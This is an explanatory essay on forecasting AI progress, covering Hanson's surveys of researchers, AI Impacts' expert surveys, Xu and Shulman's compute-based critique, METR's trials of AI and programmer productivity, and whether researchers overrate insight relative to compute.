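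Grace and colleagues also found that seniority did not predict when researchers expected HLMI. So veterans don't seem to have been more pessimistic in general, even though their answers about past progress implied a longer wait. This fits the explanation that they were averaging over slower years, although the paper measured seniority from the start of a PhD rather than the start of work in a subfield.

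AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that newer researchers overestimate how much recent work has achieved. Someone who has seen scores on a test rise for three years may not know how many earlier tests the field learned to do well on without coming much closer to human ability. The 2016 answers are not enough to distinguish such overestimation from real acceleration.

Answers from people who named a broad area such as "machine learning" implied a median wait of 32 years for human-level performance, while answers from those who named a narrow one such as robotics implied 44. This is odd, because if machine learning as a whole reaches human level, its parts should have too. Perhaps people who named the whole field were thinking of its successes, which Hanson had tried to prevent by asking about fields as they used to be.

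### Explaining the gap between the two questions

When Grace listed her nine explanations in 2015, researchers' dates were decades away, while Hanson's answers implied centuries. That gap disappeared in the 2016 survey, where the median respondent asked directly for the year when HLMI would be 50% likely put it 40 years away, or 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts also got a median of 36 years from 2020 by extrapolating past progress.

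This agreement makes some of her explanations more likely than others. Hanson might have happened to ask people who worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress. His manner might have encouraged modesty or agreement. Or the people willing to answer a question about past progress might have differed from those willing to give dates. Under any of these three explanations, the gap should shrink when a larger group from a single population answers both questions in a confidential questionnaire, and it did. We can't tell from the survey which of the three mattered most, because the 2016 respondents were also less experienced.

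Grace's inside-view explanation does less well. If asking for a date makes people too optimistic, and asking about past progress corrects this, the second question should also have produced a longer wait in 2016, but it did so only among the more experienced. Still, the exact match shouldn't count for too much. Respondents asked about occupations instead of HLMI in the same survey put a 50% chance 90 years away, and a match with that figure would have been just as easy to explain afterwards. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the questions about dates came first, so some people may have given a share that fit the date they had just written down. Probably few did, since this takes some arithmetic and the whole survey lasted about twelve minutes.

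Probably few did, since it takes some arithmetic and the whole survey lasted about twelve minutes.

Two more of her explanations are that predicting dates, or estimating past progress, is so hard that the answers mean nothing. This is fairly plausible for dates, since the answers depend on how the question is worded. For past progress, Hanson's table allows one rough check, because Cardie and Kautz both judged language, and said 20% and 10%. Those estimates seem close, but they imply waits of 80 and 180 years.

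Under the remaining three explanations, both kinds of answer could be right. Researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI without help from the rest. They may have reasons to expect acceleration that a question about the past doesn't capture. Or they may use different scales for the two halves of Hanson's question, and not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. If a field has come 5% of the way and that share doubles every ten years, a researcher could call the pace steady. The field would reach 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive decades and finish in about 43 years, whereas Hanson's calculation gives several centuries. A researcher could therefore consistently answer 5% and forecast human-level AI in forty years.

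### The compute behind twenty years of progress

Mark Xu and Carl Shulman, who both study the future of AI, developed this last possibility into an objection to Hanson's method, which Xu wrote up from interviews with Shulman. They began with an example in which $1 grows by 10% a year and takes about 241 years to reach $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years. Someone who applied Hanson's method at that point would multiply 217 by ten and expect the whole process to take about 2,170 years, although only 24 years remain.

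The account grows regularly, and the saver's figure of one tenth is correct. The forecast fails because a share of the final sum is a poor measure of progress for something that grows exponentially. Counting multiplications by ten works much better. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, and the first takes about 24 years, so this method correctly predicts a total of about 240 years.

AI research has had inputs that grow in this way. The compute available to researchers rose about a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents were judging. To assume that progress continues at the same rate for centuries is therefore to assume, on the face of it, that compute keeps growing as well. Xu and Shulman worked out what that would mean for the 372-year figure:

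1. World output grows by 3.5% a year, as it has in the past, so the money available for the largest training run grows about 10^5 times.
2. The price of compute falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so each dollar buys about 10^48 times as much.
3. Together these multiply the compute available for one training run by about 10^53.
4. OpenAI's GPT-3, which they took as the frontier, used about 10^23 FLOP. The largest run at the end of the period would therefore have about 10^76 FLOP available.

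Xu and Shulman regarded this amount of computation as absurd. It is vastly more than evolution used to produce human intelligence, and evolution worked without engineers. It is also more than today's kind of computing could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman knew that the second step exceeds physical limits. Their point was that anyone who takes the 372 years literally has to believe either that human-level AI needs an impossible amount of compute or that progress per unit of compute will become far worse than it has been.

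They had deliberately left out growth in the share of the economy spent on AI, which would have made the figure even larger. They found the result of the same calculation for the eight veterans' 142 years, about 10^43 FLOP, more arguable but still extremely high, roughly what evolution might have needed. Even the shorter estimates have a version of this problem, because the compute used in the largest deep-learning models grew about tenfold a year for several years, and nobody could sustain that for thirty years.

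Xu and Shulman concluded that researchers' estimates of their progress will rise faster as the field nears human-level AI. For example, most people would probably consider an AI system with a chimpanzee's abilities much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. A researcher judging evolution by its visible results at that point would have thought it had a very long way to go.

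### If compute is not the bottleneck

The natural reply is that progress may depend mainly on something other than compute. If researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers, the 372 years would be the time needed to find the ideas, and 10^76 FLOP would be the amount of compute available by then. The estimate would then not lead to the absurd conclusion that human-level AI requires that much compute.

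This reply is logically sound, but Hanson's other views make it hard for him to use. He has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and that researchers can explore most of them only when hardware improves. He has also measured the remaining distance in doublings of the economy rather than years. Three centuries contain twenty doublings if the economy doubles every fifteen years, and he argued that a much faster economy would complete them much sooner. He therefore seems to accept both the view that progress follows inputs and the enormous requirement that Xu and Shulman thought nobody could accept.

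Respondents to the 2016 survey also thought hardware contributed a lot to progress. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent thought that progress over the previous decade would have been 50% smaller if the cost of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. The median answer was the same for a scenario with half as much progress in algorithms. People who hold those views shouldn't expect AI to progress at a constant yearly rate regardless of what happens to compute.

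If progress does follow inputs, even someone who accepts a 5% answer would be wrong to extrapolate it over calendar time. If compute grew a thousandfold over twenty years and then began growing tenfold a year, the next thousandfold increase would take only three years. So the objection seems decisive against turning these answers into dates by a straight line. But it doesn't provide another date, because that would require knowing how much more compute is needed, as the saver knew the target was $10 billion.

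But it doesn't give a date by itself, because counting multiplications of compute helps only if someone knows how many are needed, just as the saver knew the target was $10 billion.

### How the extrapolations have fared

Extrapolating from researchers' answers failed most clearly for language. Cardie's estimate of 20% in twenty years would have put the field about a third of the way to human level by 2025, and Kautz's answer would have put it at about 15%. But by late 2025, the best models that Mertens and colleagues tested were doing most of the written job tasks acceptably. These tasks go well beyond what people working on language in the 1990s were trying to do. The models still failed often, so they hadn't reached human level on everything, but it is hard to describe their performance as 15% or even a third of the way there.

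Cardie may still have been right about the twenty years she was asked about. Programs in 2013 could translate roughly and answer simple questions, and 20% is a reasonable description of that. The assumption that the next twenty years would look the same turned out to be wrong. Kautz had said that progress in language was accelerating, but Hanson did not use that answer in his calculation.

The straight-line forecast probably failed for analogy too, though less clearly. It would have taken the field from Mitchell's 5% to between 8% and 9% of the way by 2026. Language models now often solve the kind of puzzle researchers in this field have long used, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". But a model may be relying on similar puzzles in its training data, and solving puzzles isn't the same as noticing a useful comparison in an unfamiliar situation. A researcher who took "human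 level" to mean noticing such comparisons could still give a low figure.

Dollar's answer about robotic grasping has held up better. Robots still handle unfamiliar objects much less reliably than people do. The tests by Mertens and colleagues offer no evidence against Dollar's answer, because they covered only written work, and explaining a physical task doesn't show that a model can do it. But the remaining gap doesn't confirm that robots had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability by 2014, and twelve years is too short to test a forecast that spans two thousand. Dollar had also noticed that progress was accelerating.

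Language models also undermine the practice of extrapolating each subfield separately, because one method advanced several fields at once. The models that write text can also tutor students and explain results, though imperfectly, and computer-assisted training and explaining things to people were two of the slowest fields in Hanson's table. The people Hanson asked about a single field could not have included this shared progress in their answers. It also conflicts with what Hanson told AI Impacts, that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most innovation comes from many small improvements. On that view, progress in language should do little for those two fields.

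### A better question

Most of these problems come from the wording or the calculation, and a new survey could avoid them. It should ask everyone about the same period, so that newcomers and veterans don't average over different years. Better still, it could ask how far the field had come by several dates, such as 2006, 2016 and 2026. Three estimates would show whether progress is speeding up and by how much, whereas the 2016 survey asked only which half of a respondent's career saw faster progress.

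The question should also specify what the percentage measures, because "share of the distance" could mean the share of tasks software can do or the share of the total research effort completed. A field that can do 80% of its tasks may have needed only 20% of the total effort to get there, if the remaining tasks are the hard ones. A survey could list the tasks a field was working on in 2006, ask which of them software can now do as well as a competent person, and then ask separately how much research the others still need. Fixing the list in advance would also enforce Hanson's rule about judging a field as people used to conceive of it.

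The survey could address Xu and Shulman's objection by asking each person for two forecasts of how long the remaining work will take, one assuming compute keeps growing at its recent rate and one assuming it stops growing. A researcher who gives nearly the same answer to both thinks ideas are the obstacle. If the second answer is much longer, a forecaster who wants to use the first needs to know how long compute can keep growing.

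Grace suggested testing the two styles of question on predictions that people can check sooner. A survey could ask half of its respondents when software will pass a particular test and the other half how far it has come towards passing it, then compare both sets of answers with the actual date. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* used the Brier score to grade the dates that researchers gave in 2016 for narrow tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Nobody can score an answer like "5% of the way to human level" this way, because no later event shows whether it was right.

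## Researchers' reports of how much AI speeds their own work

Nobody can time a field's progress towards human-level AI, but researchers can test a programmer's claim to work faster with AI by timing tasks done with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran this test for METR with 16 experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their task times by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%. AI has improved a great deal since then and probably does save programmers time now, but people still report larger gains than researchers find when they measure finished work.

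### METR's trial

The programmers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any corrections that reviewers asked for. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

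Earlier studies of real programming work used measures such as lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. In this trial, the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting one job into three couldn't make AI look better.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
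| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The outside experts knew how the trial worked and which projects it covered, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The machine-learning group included staff from leading AI companies but did no better than the economists, so knowing how AI works apparently did not help them predict its effect on other people's work. Both groups were less accurate than the programmers, who knew their own projects.

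The measured result also relies on what the programmers reported, since they timed themselves. But saying how long a task took is much easier than saying how long it would have taken otherwise. The programmers judged the length of tasks reasonably well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They misjudged only the difference AI made. Nobody did the same task twice, so they could not compare the time it took with AI and without.

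Becker and colleagues labelled some of the screen recordings to see how programmers spent their time. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the programmers' long familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster.

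The trial is stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. With only 16 people, the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' belief in a 20% time saving would have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

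In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty by hand.

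A trial can miss a real gain if participants hold back even a few tasks. For someone with ten two-hour tasks, an AI that halves the time on three and doesn't affect the rest saves three hours out of twenty, or 15%. If they keep those three tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so people gave up less money by refusing. Some people ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs by themselves) at once while working on something else, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one person finished none of them.

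For these reasons METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. That seems likely, but people's reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence of a large saving than it looks. METR attributes the reluctance mainly to higher expectations of what AI can do, and in the first trial such expectations were wrong. Most of the programmers in that trial kept using Cursor even though AI tools had slowed them down. People may prefer working with AI because it is easier or more pleasant.

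The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, used by people who knew a large project very well, and shouldn't be quoted as a description of AI in late 2026. The follow-up gives no reason to think people have become better at judging how much AI helps them, and METR still warns that very high self-reported gains can be unreliable.

### Counting finished work

Company records avoid the problem of refusals, because nobody has to give up AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

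The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output with their own output before using AI and with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same month. They estimated that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more.

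Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and someone who is getting more done for other reasons will also use AI more. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically conclusive. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. But they regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since this company put no limit on spending and was unusually enthusiastic about AI. Its spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

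When developers adopted AI, output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be chance. This fits METR's first trial, where people worked on large, mature projects, and suggests that studies disagree partly because they covered different kinds of code.

The extra work also doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain, wouldn't have appeared in the records.

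A developer at this company could have truthfully said that AI had greatly increased the amount of code they wrote, without knowing that a colleague was now approving twice as much of it with little or no reading. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work through later stages of this process. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted AI with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for people who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

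| What was counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Every figure in the table measures how much AI raises a programmer's output, and the largest is thirteen times the smallest. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the work people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They used the pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it, well below the 0.61 that Tadepalli assumed for AI research. With 0.25, his formula would limit the gain from automating 90% of research tasks to a factor of about 22 instead of about 370, though research may not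 resemble software production closely enough for the estimate to apply.

They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Like the company study, this one did not assign tools at random, and people may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to the adoption of coding tools without AI. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. This is a serious gap for studying AI research, because the programs that run a laboratory's experiments are not distributed through app stores.

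### How an honest answer can mislead

In an MIT Sloan article about this research, an economist at the business school says developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. They may well be right about those tasks, but people rarely spend their whole week on the tasks that AI speeds up most.

Suppose AI makes 30% of a job five times faster. In a 40-hour week, that is 12 hours of work, which now takes 2.4 hours. The other 28 hours stay the same, so the whole week's work takes 30.4 hours, and the worker is 40/30.4, or about 1.3, times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall gain is

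1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI helps with 30% of a researcher's work, the work as a whole can go at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast, even if AI does that 30% instantly. Someone who says "AI makes me five times faster" is reporting the speedup on the tasks AI helps with (*s*), and a listener who doesn't ask what share of the work those tasks make up (*p*) will greatly overestimate the overall gain.

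The overall speedup also depends on whether the 30% is a share of the working week before or after adopting AI. Suppose a programmer now spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that would have taken five times as long without AI. Doing the whole week's work without AI would take 28 + 60 = 88 hours, which is 2.2 times as long. This calculation is also correct, but it includes work that the programmer might never have done without AI.

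METR (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which an academic uses AI to build a small website. If the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken thirty times as long by hand, the whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, and the academic can claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is no more useful than whatever the academic would otherwise have done in those four hours, AI has not made the week's work any more valuable.

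METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the value. It asked one question about speed and three about value, such as how many people with the same skills but no AI a team would need to replace the respondent. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected a wider gap because it thought many people were using AI for things that were barely worth doing.

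The answers about value may still be too high. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The survey covered a broader group, so both results could be true, but the trial's participants had been just as confident that AI helped them. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public results for only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

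METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They knew about the trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample as a whole is far from representative.

A separate note by METR (2026) estimated time savings from the records of seven of its technical staff's conversations with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. The note's author treats these figures as a loose upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity is substantially lower, because people who do some tasks ten times faster probably don't create ten times as much value.

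### Staff surveys at AI companies

AI companies ask their employees similar questions to judge how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic publishes the answers in its system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. METR reports that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people, and that the card for Claude Mythos uses a Slack poll of 130 people.

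In a group of fewer than 20, one or two people can move the median. A larger poll reduces that problem but not the others. Employees are rating their own productivity with nothing to compare it to, which is also why the programmers in METR's trial misjudged theirs. METR suspects that employees also count the time their present tasks would have taken without AI, as in the calculation that gave 2.2 instead of 1.3.

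If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they reported the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used, METR's survey can be used to make a very rough correction. Its median answers for value were between about half and two-thirds of its median for speed, and the same proportions would reduce the fourfold gain to roughly 1.9 to 2.7. But Anthropic's engineers may not resemble METR's respondents. Anthropic's engineers have generous access to the newest models, and AI may be better suited to writing code for a new experiment than to editing a ten-year-old program.

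Even if each employee really did twice as much work, research would not go twice as fast, because experiments also need compute. METR regards even its questions about value as only a proxy for what matters to it, how much AI speeds up AI progress. It recommends that companies ask managers, or staff whose job is to study productivity, instead of relying on people to rate themselves. A manager can see whether a team has delivered twice as much, though managers who have just bought expensive tools may also want to believe the tools work.

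### Interviews with researchers

An interviewer can ask what someone means by "five times faster", which is usually impossible in a questionnaire. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about automating AI research, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or recommendations. This is a reasonable way to find people who have thought about the question, but it means the participants are unusual among AI researchers.

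Most participants described a similar sequence, in which AI would first help people write code, then take over parts of a research project, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, whereas academics more often expected to need new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between thinking of a good experiment and carrying it out, and often expected the thinking to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit.

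Participants gave their own explanations for the split. A former company researcher said people inside the laboratories had watched one objection after another turn out to be false as models improved. Current employees said their managers encouraged them to discuss AI that improves itself. By contrast, a doctoral student said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said colleagues took a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

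Researchers on both sides hear mostly from people who agree with them, and participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did. Their opinions aren't fully independent, because the eleven company researchers come from a handful of companies and the nine academics learned the same scepticism. The company researchers have better information about recent models. They have also seen old objections fail, but that isn't evidence against a new one, such as a shortage of compute.

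The study's counts call for some caution. A single author devised the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted participants' answers for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. In the results, only 10 of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this. Adding the six who gave mixed answers brings the total to 16, still one fewer than in the abstract.

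Two earlier interview studies were smaller still. According to Field and colleagues, David Owen interviewed eight researchers about the tasks in AI research and when AI might do them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five researchers what would hold progress back if AI had fully automated the work. Samples this small can't show how common a view is among researchers, but they are useful for collecting reasons, which others can then test on a larger group or against company records.

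### What people know and what records show

METR learned by asking programmers in its second trial that they were holding back the tasks best suited to AI. The recorded times alone would have misled METR. They showed a small saving that could have been due to chance, so anyone might have concluded that AI still did little for good programmers. Only the programmers knew which tasks they had left out and why, because the records could cover only completed work.

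Asking researchers directly may become more important if companies keep their best research systems to themselves. Public data on code and apps would then be poor evidence of what those systems can do, and employees would be among the few people who could describe them. A researcher at a nonprofit told Field and colleagues that the most useful step would be to measure AI's effect on research directly inside the leading companies.

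Records are better than self-reports at showing problems that fall on someone else. A developer who writes twice as much code sees the gain immediately, but a colleague has to deal with the longer review queue, and another department may be responsible for an app that few people download. A survey of individual programmers would not have shown that a 180% increase in commits came with only 30% more releases. A survey of reviewers might have shown part of this, which is a good reason to survey people at every stage of the work.

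Respondents to METR's survey expected, at the median, that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, compared with 2 times in March 2026. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether they later report the gain they expected. Testing whether the gain is real would require another trial. METR has considered one in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, but expects that even more people would refuse to take part.

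## Whether researchers overstate the part played by insight and theory

Anyone who forecasts AI has to assume something about what causes progress. Hanson and others have accused researchers of giving too much credit to insight and theory, which they admire, and too little to faster computers, more data and many small improvements. This accusation doesn't fit well with what researchers told AI Impacts when it asked what had mattered over the previous decade. They ranked cheaper computing first, tied in one survey with better algorithms. Researchers do expect ideas to matter more in future, but nobody has measured the causes of progress well enough to show that this expectation is wrong.

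### Simple essences and small steps

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson described how people might come to overstate the part played by insight. Academics like to reduce a subject to a few powerful ideas, as physicists do with quantum mechanics and some philosophers do with utilitarianism. People used to this may expect intelligence to have a simple essence too, and expect AI to leap ahead once somebody finds it. Hanson thought admiration for brilliant individuals encouraged the mistake. People suppose that the mathematician John von Neumann's mind was better than other minds in about five ways, when it might have been better in a hundred thousand.

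Hanson argued that firms, nations and living things get ahead mostly through many small advantages. He gave the example of locomotives. The performance of the best one available has sometimes jumped since about 1800, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas occur, but they usually need many smaller ones to work.

Hanson also used citation patterns to argue that progress in AI, as in other fields, should come mainly in small pieces. In every academic field, most papers receive few citations, and the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. This is true even in mathematics, where a few deep theorems seem to matter enormously.

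Citation counts are weaker evidence for this than locomotive speeds, because they measure how often other authors mentioned a paper rather than how well something performs. If mathematics and engineering have the same citation curve, the curve may reflect how academics cite more than how ideas accumulate. Hanson acknowledged that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations don't capture.

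Even if most innovations are small, the few large ones may still account for most of the progress. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 innovations, and we rank them from the largest (*k* = 1) to the smallest (*k* = 1,000). Their shares of total progress depend on how quickly size falls with rank:

| Size of innovation number *k* | Largest one | Largest ten | Smallest 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√*k* | 1.6% | 8% | 70% |
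| 1/*k* | 13% | 39% | 31% |
| 1/*k*² | 61% | 94% | 0.5% |

In all three rows, most innovations are far smaller than the largest, but the top ten contribute from 8% to 94% of the progress, depending on the row. Hanson's view of AI requires something like the first row. His evidence supports that pattern for locomotives, but finding out which row describes AI would require measuring how much each AI innovation contributed.

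### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), made a similar accusation. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had proved the most effective by a large margin, beating methods that relied on people's knowledge of the problem.

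Sutton attributed researchers' preference for built-in knowledge to the length of a research project. He observed that most research proceeds as if the available computing power were constant. This is nearly true over a few years, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results in that time. Over a somewhat longer period, computers become far more powerful.

Suppose a hand-built rule improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If the price of compute falls tenfold every 7.7 years, as Xu and Shulman assumed, a rival without the rule needs almost eight years to match the program's current performance, which is longer than most projects last. The program with the rule would stay ahead if it gained as much from faster machines as its rival did. Sutton argues that it often gains less, because built-in knowledge makes programs more complicated and harder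 to scale up.

One of Sutton's examples is chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching vast numbers of positions with special hardware. Many researchers had spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers". They said that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy. Chess is a less clear example than he suggests, because Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge that its designers had worked out with grandmasters.

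Sutton and Hanson agree that researchers overrate cleverness, but they disagree about what matters more. Hanson points to many specialised tools, while Sutton thinks a few general methods are enough if they can use ever more computation. Sutton's view is closer to the simple essence that Hanson tells people not to expect, so evidence that compute matters supports Sutton's criticism of researchers but not necessarily Hanson's.

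Hanson thinks most innovation consists of small steps, but his own post of August 2012 is an example of how easily someone can overrate theory. Looking back over two decades, he wrote that the "neats", who wanted AI to rest on mathematics, had easily beaten the "scruffs", who put together whatever worked. When he presented a paper on probability in 1991, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI if it used maths, but by 2012 maths and theory were well accepted. He even thought one could say that progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book, a work of theory, had been such a big advance.

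A few weeks later, the neural network AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards designed for video games. Their basic training method dated from the 1980s, but they also used newer ideas, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the photographs.

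Hanson was right about what the field respected in August 2012, but the approach that dominated the next decade depended more on large datasets and graphics cards than on the probability theory he had praised.

### What researchers said about the past decade

The 2016 medians of 50% for computing costs and for algorithms came from a set of five questions, each about a decade in which one cause of progress had been weaker. AI Impacts asked the questions again in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The table gives the median answers from both years.

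| Imagined change over the decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Computing costs fall fivefold instead of twentyfold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Each 2016 figure comes from only 59 to 71 of the 352 people in Grace and colleagues' sample. In 2023, respondents again thought that slowing the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, but this time they ranked algorithmic progress near the bottom, along with researcher effort. If they overrated insight and their own contribution, they should have ranked algorithmic progress at the top and researcher effort higher than they did.

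This ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the questions didn't reduce every cause by the same amount. Halving researcher effort removes a factor of two, but if computing costs fall fivefold instead of twentyfold, a dollar buys a quarter as much computation at the end of the decade. The 2016 questions also included sample answers, which were 75% and 20% for computing, 50% and 20% for researcher effort, and 20% for the other three. Respondents may have shifted their answers towards these samples, which would have raised computing the most. The median answer for algorithms was 50% despite a sample answer of 20%, so algorithms might have ranked first with neutral wording.

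The answers are also inconsistent with each cause having made a separate contribution. If the contributions were separate, halving algorithmic progress could remove at most half of all progress, and only if algorithms had produced all of it. Taken literally, the median of 50% therefore attributes all progress to algorithms and none to hardware or data. The scenario in the computing question removes about 46% of the fall in costs, measured on a logarithmic scale (1 − log 5/log 20), so a median of 50% or 60% would attribute more than 100% of progress to computing.

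Some respondents probably misunderstood the questions, since surprisingly many in 2023 answered 0% or 100%. Others may have thought that the causes depend on each other, so that a good algorithm achieves little without a fast computer. If so, they were right to give answers that don't add up, but we can't use the medians to divide credit among the causes.

Interviews give some support to the ranking. *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), a blog post, reports the views of someone at a leading industry laboratory who thought that hardware and data had almost entirely determined the pace of progress. This person said that with the hardware and data of 2017, researchers in the mid-1950s would have needed only ten or twenty years to match 2017's AI. They thought AlphaGo won at Go about a decade earlier than many people had expected because a company had put far more engineers and hardware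 into the problem than anyone before. With academic budgets, they said, it probably would have taken nearly the full ten years.

Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson's interviews about fully automated research, published as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, support the same conclusion. Most of the five researchers expected the main limit to be the running time of experiments, which is a limit on compute. The sample is very small, but these researchers aren't relying on a great theory, and neither were the median respondents to the larger surveys. The evidence is against the claim that AI researchers credit past progress mainly to insight.

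### What researchers say they need

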